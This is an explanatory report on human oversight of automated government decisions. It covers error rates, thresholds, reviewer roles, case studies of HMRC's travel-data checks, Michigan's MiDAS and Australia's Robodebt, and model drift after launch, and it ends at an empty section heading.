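# Human oversight of automated decisions: monitoring, review of unusual cases, appeals and non-digital access

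## What automated decisions are and where people take part in them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or settles in practice, by applying rules or a statistical model to data. Public bodies make such decisions about benefits, taxes and land registration, and companies make them about loans and job applications. Even a short program that compares an income with a legal limit can decide a claim, so the software need not be artificial intelligence. *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish business information service YTJ, defines it as an authority processing an application without an officer verifying and approving the decision.

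Organisations automate decisions to save time and money and to treat like cases alike. Most keep some staff involved because the software makes mistakes. Human oversight means that assigned people monitor an automated system and step in when it errs or meets a case it cannot handle. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight has to be set up deliberately, by appointing people, training them and giving them the means to intervene. It succeeds if it makes harms fewer and milder, which a person's presence alone does not guarantee.

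### One claim from start to finish

Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, publishes a list of the decisions it automates. One of them concerns bills submitted for payment by people on social assistance, a means-tested benefit. According to Kela's *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen*, software may reject a bill for a health appointment the customer did not use, because basic social assistance does not cover that expense.

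The software first receives the bill and its type. It checks the type against the rule, then checks further conditions required for automatic handling. If they all hold, it rejects the bill and issues a written decision. Kela delivers the decision through its online service, OmaKela, and also by post if the customer asks. Kela's automated decisions include a notice that no person made them, a contact for questions and instructions for appealing.

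That chain has no score, because a bill either fits the rule or does not. A statistical system adds a score and a threshold. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for an employment service. A model uses facts about a job-seeker, such as age, gender and care duties, to predict an outcome such as the probability that this person will find work within three months. The algorithm turns the prediction into a recommendation, such as a place on a training course, and an official makes the final choice.

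Turning a probability into a yes or no requires a threshold, the score at which the answer changes. The model may give someone a score of 0.4, but whether that person gets a course depends on the budget and on which mistake the agency would rather make.

### How different systems go wrong

If a programmer misreads the statute when writing a fixed rule, the software quickly repeats the mistake for everyone the rule covers. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, warns in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that automation can produce a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period. Fixed rules also work badly where judgement is needed, as when some laws require a decision on whether a person made "reasonable efforts" or is "fit and proper". According to OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025), Senate committees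 look out for systems that would apply preset criteria inflexibly where the merits of the individual case should count. Kela responds to this problem by automating only matters that it considers indisputable, and it does not use rules derived from machine learning in automated decisions.

A statistical model's errors are more scattered. The model learns from past cases, and among people with similar circumstances it gets most right and some wrong. It tends to do worst on kinds of people who were rare in the data. The cause of an error is also harder to find. The Washington think tank Brookings points out in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but it may be hard to explain or reproduce an AI system's reasons for suggesting that an agency deny a benefit.

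Language models generate text that reads well whether or not it is true. A model summarising a medical report may omit an important sentence or add a fact that is not in the file. It may also answer the same question differently on another day. For now, governments mostly use these models to support decisions rather than make them. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 15 of 36 member countries use generative AI for reports or summaries that inform decision-making. This can still do harm, since an official who reads only the summary will not see what it left out.

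### Counting errors

Suppose a model estimates the probability that the claimant is ineligible for each of 1,000 benefit claims, and careful re-examination later establishes which claimants were ineligible. The numbers here are invented.

| Score for ineligibility | Claims | In fact ineligible | In fact eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Above 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
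| All claims | 1,000 | 92 | 908 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the agency refuses 50 claims. Ten of those claimants are eligible, so they are false positives, because "positive" here means a finding of ineligibility. The agency also pays 52 ineligible claimants, who are false negatives. The error rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong, is 62 in 1,000, or 6.2%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the false negatives to 17 but raises the false positives to 75, which means the agency refuses 75 people money that the law owes them. The error rate is 9.2%. An agency that ignored the model and paid everybody would have the same error rate, because it would pay all 92 ineligible claimants, but it would not refuse anyone who was eligible.

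A confidence score is a number that the software attaches to an output to express how likely that output is to be right. If a claim scores 0.05 for ineligibility, the software approves it with a confidence of 0.95. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends such scores to help staff judge whether to rely on an output. The software can also use the scores to choose which cases to pass to a person, which is called referral. If it decides only the claims in the top and bottom rows of the table and refers the middle 100 to staff, it makes 27 errors in 900 decisions, or 3%.

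All of this assumes that the scores are accurate, as they are in the table, where 80% of the claimants above 0.6 are ineligible. Real scores can be very inaccurate. They also reflect only the data the model received, so a claimant whose hardship isn't recorded may be wrongly refused with high confidence.

### Where people come in

People shape an automated system before it runs by writing its rules or choosing its model and threshold. Once it is running, the main distinction is between approving each decision and supervising the system as a whole. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. No decision is issued without an approver, whereas a supervisor can only stop or change decisions that would otherwise go out. An influential scale of automation places the two roles at adjacent levels, level 5 (the computer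 acts if a human approves) and level 6 (the computer acts unless a human vetoes in time). Baum and Laux argue that this small step on the scale gives the person a different kind of role.

When approvers are ill, decisions stop and the backlog is visible, but when supervisors are ill, the system keeps making decisions and perhaps nobody notices. Approval takes staff time for every case, however, which encourages people to click through. Baum and Laux note that a mandatory sign-off still holds up each decision until someone gives it, however routine it becomes. A rule that a person must approve every decision therefore does not show that anybody examined the case.

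A supervisor who watches decisions live, or checks a batch before its release, can still protect the claimants concerned. If the supervisor only reads the logs a week later, any changes they make to the system will affect only later claimants, unless the organisation also reopens the old cases.

Staff also decide the cases that the software refers to them. Kela's *Kansaneläkkeen maksamisen automaattinen keskeyttäminen*, on the automatic suspension of national pension payments, describes limits in the rules that always send a matter to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert staff when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, or when someone reports hardship without documents. A person decides those claims, and the system processes the rest without staff involvement.

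An appeal happens after the decision, and only if the person affected asks the organisation or an outside body to look at it again. The Finnish Centre for Pensions' *Automated processing* describes how this works for A1 certificates, which show which country's social security covers someone working abroad. A refused applicant can appeal to the Pension Appeal Board and then to the Insurance Court. As an earlier safeguard, the centre automates only the granting of certificates, and an employee issues every refusal.

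Kela, by contrast, automates some refusals. For example, it automatically refuses social assistance when the customer has sent no bank statements and nothing else in the case rules out automatic processing. It also issues automatic proposals on student aid, which become final unless the student requests a review. A student who misses or does not understand the proposal letter may therefore never get a person involved in the case.

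Finally, some people need an employee to get their facts into the system. They use a non-digital channel, meaning the telephone, paper, an office visit or a helper. Kela delivers more than 80% of its letters only electronically, but posts letters to customers who do not use OmaKela or who have chosen paper (Kela, 2026).

### When a recommendation is a decision

Software can automate part of a decision even when an official makes the final choice. By the time the official sees a score or suggestion, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. The EDPS therefore considers it a mistake to assume, as many organisations do, that nothing is automated when the software is described as advisory. If the official accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one, and some researchers call this "quasi-automation".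 The tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong is called automation bias.

The EDPS illustrates the point with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but observers reported that officers frequently followed the tool. Because this evidence is not a count of overrides (cases in which an officer replaced the tool's output with a different decision), it cannot establish how far the tool determined the decisions.

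Officials do not always follow a tool's recommendations. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that an official could change the overall results significantly even when allowed to alter only a limited share of the recommendations. Whether a tool recommends or decides in practice therefore depends on how often reviewers (the people who examine individual outputs and can change them) do so, and whether they have the time, information and authority for it. The Australian policy paper *A new framework for automated decision-making in government*, for example, cites reports that government tools calculate aged care and disability support packages with no human decision-maker able to override the result.

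Organisations have reason to say that a system "recommends" rather than "decides", because safeguards often depend on the label. In 2024 US agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. In 2025 the test narrowed to AI whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their flag, nine of them Justice Department tools for law enforcement. For over half of the 32, agencies explained the change by saying that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. European law has moved the other way on at least one point. Baum and Laux mention that the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

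### How widely governments automate

International surveys count uses of AI, which is a poor measure of automated decisions. They can miss rule-based programs that make many decisions, and they also count chatbots that don't make any. The Finnish Tax Administration, for example, bars AI from making decisions but may settle a tax matter entirely by automation, according to YTJ. Surveys can also miss older AI tools. According to OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, officials said some have become so ordinary that agencies no longer report them.

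With that caution, the OECD found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government in 2025. Of the 36, 27 (75%) used it in public services, up from 22 of 33 in 2023. Germany and the United States did not take part. Only 11 of the 36 countries audit systems after deployment, and only 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, including 1,818 that agencies had deployed or piloted. Brookings counts 445 as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The figures for growth since 2024 are less reliable because the two sources start from different totals for that year and report increases of 105% and 69%.

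Disclosure of automated decisions also varies. Britain has published 125 records of government algorithmic tools, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The Australian information commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that 17% disclosed that they do so.

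Figures on the share of decisions that are automated are rarer and more informative. The National Land Survey of Finland's *Data balance sheet* reports that software resolved 64% of mortgage cases in 2024. *Clear News* (2026), a collection of plain-language Finnish news from Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, reports that Kela had automated about 20% of its decision-making by February 2026 and is buying a system meant to automate about 80%. Kela plans the first wider deployment for the second half of 2027. Finnish law does not allow discretionary benefits such as social assistance to be fully automated, but Kela already automates some parts of social assistance that it considers to need no discretion.

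### The work that remains

As the share of automated decisions grows, three tasks remain for people: catching degradation, deciding unusual cases, and serving those who cannot use the digital service. Degradation is a fall in the quality of a system's decisions after launch, whatever its cause.

These three tasks may be assigned to separate units, but they all need staff who know how to decide a claim by hand, and such staff are scarce. These staff can notice that a month's refusals look strange, work out what to do with contradictory income records, and tell from a confused telephone call which fact the form failed to capture. Demand for the three tasks also tends to rise together. When a system gets worse, it issues more wrong refusals, which lead to more calls and appeals just when staff are needed to look for the fault.

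Kela says that automation lets it move resources to customer advice and support. Its *Background, solutions and data security of the Eepos programme* also presents the new system as preparation for a future with less money and fewer qualified employees. Automation can serve either purpose, but staff time cut to save money is not available for advice or checking.

In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), New Zealand's Public Service Association warns that the Ministry of Social Development no longer has the staff to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The union is fighting job cuts, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the wrongly suspended payments it cites followed a hurried law change that people, not software, had processed. Still, employees clearing a backlog of paperwork have less time to check what the software sends out.

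## What happened when human checks were removed

In Britain, Michigan and Australia, public agencies used matched records to find people who had received too much in benefits, and dropped checks that experienced staff used to make. Later reviews counted many of the wrong decisions, so we can estimate what the missing checks would have caught.

### Child benefit and travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must generally live in the UK, but most don't have to reconfirm anything until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates with a baby and tells nobody may receive the money for years. To find such people, HMRC used airline passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated the results in *HMRC's use of travel data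 to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Both departments knew that the records could not establish where anyone lived. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip can look as if they left. A person who flies out and returns by ferry appears to be still abroad.

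Experienced compliance staff therefore looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct tax from wages, before HMRC contacted anyone. A person with a British job during or after the supposed absence had probably not emigrated. The lookup takes some judgement, because a payment may be a pension, the employer may be international, and a company director's salary is weak evidence of where the director lives. It also misses the self-employed, who are not in PAYE.

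Staff cleared 527 of 4,183 matches this way. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. That was a good result, and HMRC decided to expand the matching.

HMRC had planned to staff the August 2025 rollout with experienced people from tax credits, an older benefit that had closed that April. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after it had suspended payments. A workshop of operational and policy staff made this decision. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

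By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the same number of payments. Travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Weekly calls from claimants rose from 132 in mid-September to 3,205 at the end of October. The problem was especially bad in Northern Ireland, because residents who flew out and came home across the land border with Ireland looked like emigrants. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible.

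HMRC stopped opening enquiries and trained the new staff to do a simplified PAYE check after all. By the middle of November it had reinstated 5,327 payments on that basis. The National Audit Office compared the two stages using figures from April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
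| Found eligible by other means | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing check does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the PAYE check cleared, whether it came early or late. Two other things had changed. The Home Office had searched five years of travel instead of one, which can pick up absences that ended years ago, and HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun. HMRC also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. HMRC attributes the difference to these telephone confirmations, and the National Audit Office agrees that they probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the people counted as eligible may not have been.

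The missing check affected whose payments stopped. In the pilot, 34 of every 100 matches were eligible people who lost their payments while HMRC made enquiries. In the rollout, the figure was 59, and it would have been 37 if staff had first made even the simplified check. The pilot's stricter check would have spared fewer people, about 3,000 at its rate of 13%. With either check, thousands of eligible families would still have lost payments for a time because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries, a fault also present in the pilot.

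HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end anyone's entitlement. Staff suspended each payment manually and read the evidence that claimants sent before making a final decision. By this account, a person was involved in every decision, but the rollout still removed the check that mattered, because the staff suspending payments had little other evidence to compare with the travel match.

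HMRC relaunched the exercise in March 2026. It now makes the PAYE check first, uses sea and rail records as well as flights, excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, and gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. It began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how every case was handled. Marks reports that HMRC had closed about 650 cases by 27 July and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. That share may still change considerably, because ineligible claims took longer to confirm in the first rollout. The share found ineligible in that rollout rose from 8% in December to 41% by February and has since settled at 39%, or about 9,300 people. HMRC puts the public money protected at around £60 million.

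### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to automatically accuse claimants of fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency had laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate such cases.

MiDAS searched claimants' and employers' records for discrepancies and sent a questionnaire to the claimant's account on the benefits website. People had little reason to open that account once their benefits ended, but they had only 10 days to answer. They then received a letter stating that they had committed fraud, and after a 30-day appeal period the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The fine was 400%, so the total bill was about five times the original benefit.

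Lawyers for the accused worked out some of the rules behind the accusations. One rule spread a person's wages over a whole quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 early in 2015, lost his job in early February and claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had been earning $723.62 a week while he claimed to be unemployed. Under another rule, the employer's account prevailed if it conflicted with the worker's. Carmelita Colvin understood that she had been laid off, but her employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. At a hearing years later, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An investigator who telephoned those involved in 2014 might well have learned this.

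In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished re-examining 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved by itself, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

The 93% error rate given in many accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial audit of about 22,000 computer-decided cases. The 85% rate is the better figure because it covers 40,195 cases, nearly twice as many. If those include all the audited cases, the agency reversed roughly three-quarters of the rest.

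The difference between 85% and 44% does not reliably measure how much the investigators helped, because their cases were not assigned at random and may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The count also includes only people whom the agency penalised, so it leaves out anyone an investigator had cleared. Investigators may therefore have prevented more wrong accusations than the comparison suggests.

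The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This claim deserves some caution, because averaged wages are poor evidence of overpayment as well as of fraud. Still, the distinction matters for what the missing human check would have caught. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records cannot establish intent, so someone has to ask the claimant.

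44% is a terrible result for cases that staff had handled, even on the most favourable reading. Part-way through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that had some staff involvement, and it gave its reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, staff had relied on the same faulty calculation as the computer, which averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the reviewers reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 5% they found no overpayment, without which there can be no fraud.

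Some people whose fraud findings were reversed because of wage averaging may have cheated, since the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied week-by-week wages, and many employers would not. But the agency had the burden of proof and had imposed the penalties without meeting it. In August 2015 it stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases, and since then only trained staff have made fraud findings.

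### Robodebt

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale in its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) contains long extracts from the Commission's overview.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers read the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department decided whether to claim a debt only after these checks.

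Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt using only the employer's total. It proposed to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old pace. It told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, could not prove otherwise, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights of the employment period and calculated a debt from the result.

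The law, however, based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefit only while she isn't earning, and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If a recipient may earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit falls, the software calculates an overpayment in all 13, although she owes nothing. Students were a common case because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

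A compliance officer with the student's payslips would have seen the problem at once, but the department had designed the scheme to avoid such checks. It left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

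In one of those trials, in 2015, staff ran a manual version of the scheme and also relied on the tax office figure when a recipient did not respond. The valuable part of the old process was the duty to obtain real pay records before claiming a debt, so putting employees back without that duty would not have been enough.

People also noticed the error but could not stop it. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The appeals tribunal set aside debts for the same reason, but the Department of Human Services corrected only those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. According to the opening chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, the government left more than 200 adverse rulings unappealed, which kept the issue out of public view, and tribunals corrected only an estimated 0.05% of the debts.

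The government stopped basing debts on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that averaging could not prove a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion and says that some people affected went without food or died by suicide.

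The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended that government websites explain automated decisions in plain language, that agencies open their rules to independent experts, and that a public body be given the power to audit the systems. It also recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable recipients. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

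### Why people are still needed

In each case an agency used records for a purpose they did not quite fit. A list of passengers made before a flight does not establish where a family lives, and annual pay reported for tax does not establish what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Better software could have fixed some of this, because HMRC already held the PAYE records and a program could do much of the lookup. But in Michigan and Australia the missing fact was often in an employer's payroll or a claimant's memory, and the agency had to obtain it. A questionnaire left unread in an online account is a poor substitute for a person who can work out which fact is missing and whom to ask.

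Averaging could produce a false debt even from accurate data. The student's annual income was correct to the dollar, but the rule wrongly assumed a steady wage. Whoever writes a rule has certain circumstances in mind, and the rule can fail people whose circumstances differ, such as the casual worker, the family near a land border, or the woman whose employer never made clear whether she still had a job. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as a system of rules with no ability to depart from defined actions. A caseworker with enough authority can depart from those actions and tell whoever wrote the rule that it is wrong.

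Without human checks, a single mistake could also reach many more people. After September 2016, Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of files compliance officers had previously reviewed in a year. In the old system, an officer who misunderstood the law could harm the people whose files he handled, and a colleague might notice. Slow manual review also forced the department to choose its cases. The Commission thought that the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money, so much of the extra volume consisted of small debts or debts that did not exist.

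Human assessors also misclassify people, and their decisions can be inconsistent. Two officials may read the same file differently, and one official may be stricter on a bad day. Researchers call this variation noise, and software that applies a fixed rule avoids it. *Automated States* credits earlier automation in Australia's benefits agency with preventing some of the worst errors as the agency cut staff and lost expertise. Experiments on reviewers' accuracy also give little reason to be confident that people will spot a machine's mistakes.

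In the year to September 2016, after the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped letting its computer decide fraud cases, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decisions in 41% of all the cases before them. This is a rough indication rather than an error rate for human staff, because the figure covers every kind of dispute, people tend to appeal when they think they can win, and the agency points out that hearings often bring out facts it never had. Some of the decisions may also date from before the change. Even so, a rate this high shows that putting people back in charge did not solve the agency's problem.

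Consistency is less valuable when the rule is bad. Income averaging treated people with the same annual income and employment period alike, even when their working years had nothing in common. The better argument for automation is that it finds things people miss. HMRC used travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it, which its older methods had not done reliably. The relaunched exercise still searches travel records, but staff check each match before any payment stops. This process is slower, with almost 4,100 enquiries opened in about five months, compared with more than 5,000 in a week at the peak of the first rollout. Marks expects the measure to save less than the £350 million the government forecast.

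## Why an automated system gets worse after launch

Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software were wrong from their first day. Other systems work well at first and get worse later, sometimes without anyone changing the code. Developers fit a statistical model to past cases and write fixed rules to match the law at the time, but the applicants, the records about them and the law all keep changing.

A good test result before launch does not rule out a later decline. Developers usually test a model on cases set aside from those they have collected. These cases come from the same period as the training cases, so a model can do well on them and still fail on later data, as *Drift Happens* (2026) points out.

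Statisticians describe the changes using x for the facts the system has about a case and y for the right answer. P(x) is how common each combination of facts is among incoming cases, and a change in it is called data drift. P(y|x) is the probability that a given answer is right for a case with those facts, and a change in it is called concept drift. P(y), the base rate, is the share of all cases with a given answer, such as the share of claims that are fraudulent. It is the average of P(y|x) over all incoming cases, so it changes only if P(x) or P(y|x) does.

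### Data drift

HMRC caused some data drift itself when it expanded its Child Benefit checks, because it searched further back in travel records than it had in the pilot and found older matches.

More often the change comes from outside. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients by their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days, using data such as clinic visits, earlier hospital stays and blood tests. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Nineteen of the inputs shifted markedly, mostly between 2019 and 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic moved appointments from the clinic to the telephone. A patient with few recorded office visits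 might have been healthy or might have been ill and consulting a doctor from home.

The researchers then refitted the model without the inputs they suspected, and its performance fell just as much. Data drift is therefore a reason to look for a problem, but it may not be the cause.

### A changed base rate

Suppose a flag catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The figures are invented. If fraud becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the flag becomes much less reliable:

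| Per 1,000 claims | Fraud at 5% | Fraud at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 10 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Honest claims flagged | 19 | 19.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 29% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 97.1% | 97.8% |

For a base rate b, the share of flags that are right is 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.02(1 − b)). About 20 honest people per 1,000 claims are flagged in both columns, so honest claimants as a group are no worse off. But an official who suspends payment on every flag used to be right two times in three and is now right less than one time in three. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a manager who watches only that figure would think the system had improved.

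The veterans' risk score followed this pattern. The share of patients who died or were admitted to hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share of high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The lower rate of deaths and admissions explains nearly all of the second drop, because the system always flags the top tenth of patients and it caught about 48% of deaths and admissions in both the first and the last year. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this drop produced about 18,000 additional false positives, though overall accuracy stayed about the same.

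They link the fall in the base rate to the pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals, but that is probably not the whole explanation. The largest drop, from 3.9% to 3.1%, was among veterans scored in December 2019 and followed up in March 2020, so most of that period came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. They add that better data and new diagnostic criteria can also change a base rate. A monitoring team that saw only the drop could not tell which of these had happened.

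### Concept drift and people who adapt

If equally ill patients start staying away from hospital, the same medical record implies a lower chance of admission. This kind of change is called concept drift. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several years of predictions about which children in an emergency department would need a hospital bed. With weekly retraining, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual admission rates by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Without any retraining, the gap was 5.2 points, which the study attributes to concept drift. The model that was never retrained could still usefully rank children by their chance of admission, but a hospital that added up its probabilities to plan beds would get a less accurate forecast.

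Concept drift can also arise because people change how they apply. Writing a careful, tailored proposal used to take a freelancer time, so the proposal gave employers some evidence of the freelancer's commitment. With language models, writing one takes almost no effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that after language models became widely used, the quality of a proposal no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the hiring platform's own AI tool, the better-looking ones had taken less effort.

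According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), employers began to give cover letters less weight within six months of the appearance of a tool for writing them. Screening software trained on older applications would keep scoring polished letters highly until somebody retrained it or removed the letter from its inputs. An honest applicant who uses a writing tool weakens the signal as much as a dishonest one does.

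### Broken data feeds

A sound model can produce bad results when its input data is wrong. Equifax is one of three large American companies that supply lenders with credit scores. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, reports that flawed code at Equifax in March 2022 led to inaccurate scores for hundreds of thousands of consumers. A wrong score looks like any other score, so a lender's software would process it as usual.

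Errors can also return after someone has corrected them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), the federal regulator, found that Equifax sometimes let companies that report debts overwrite corrected entries with the files they sent. It also found that Equifax did not meaningfully audit the bankruptcy data it received from a vendor. A lender that receives the data several steps later has little chance of finding out where a mistake began.

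### A change in the law that the code misses

In April 2022 the Australian parliament changed "must" to "may" in a rule on unemployment payments. Until then, officials had to reduce or cancel a job-seeker's payment if the person persistently failed to meet requirements, such as attending appointments, and had no reasonable excuse. After the change, they also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, the job-seeker had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

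Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse for a failure that called for cancellation, the computer still cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully in this way before the employment department paused such cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the pause.

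The department had described the amendment as bringing the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the computer cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording, which was never designed to support automation. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefit, asked about the missing "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet, but it raised no further concerns after a meeting four days later.

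Quality checks missed the error for a similar reason. Both agencies assumed that the automated step was lawful, so they mainly checked whether staff had made sound decisions and whether the software followed its business rules. The resulting error rate could have been zero even if every cancellation was unlawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to stop.

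This happened even though an official was involved in every case. The officials judged each excuse, as the old law required, but neither their procedures nor the software prompted them to take the extra step.

Repeated changes to software can do damage too. A June 2025 review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the same system had become increasingly unstable, and that successive changes had unexpectedly harmed job-seekers.

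### Training on past decisions

Developers often retrain a model on recent cases to keep up with drift. If the model helped decide those cases, its mistakes can enter the new training data. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records contain no evidence that a refusal was wrong.

A chance difference in how many claims an agency checks can become permanent if a model is trained on the results. In an invented example, 4% of claims are ineligible in each of two districts. The agency checks 200 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and finds 8 and 4 ineligible. A model trained on these counts rates the first district as twice as risky. The agency then checks 250 claims there and 50 in the second, and finds 10 and 2. The first district now looks five times as risky, although nothing about its residents has changed. Dividing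 the number of ineligible claims found by the number checked would reveal the mistake, provided the agency chose the claims at random within each district.

Robodebt did not learn from data, but a model trained to predict the debts that came from its income averaging would have wrongly learned to treat irregular work as a sign of overpayment. The model would still have looked accurate whenever its developers tested it on more of the same debts.

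Good decisions can distort the data as well. If nurses call the patients with the highest risk scores and keep some of them out of hospital, the records will show high-scoring patients doing well. A model retrained on those records may give similar patients lower scores, and they may miss calls that could have kept them out of hospital.

### Silent updates of language models

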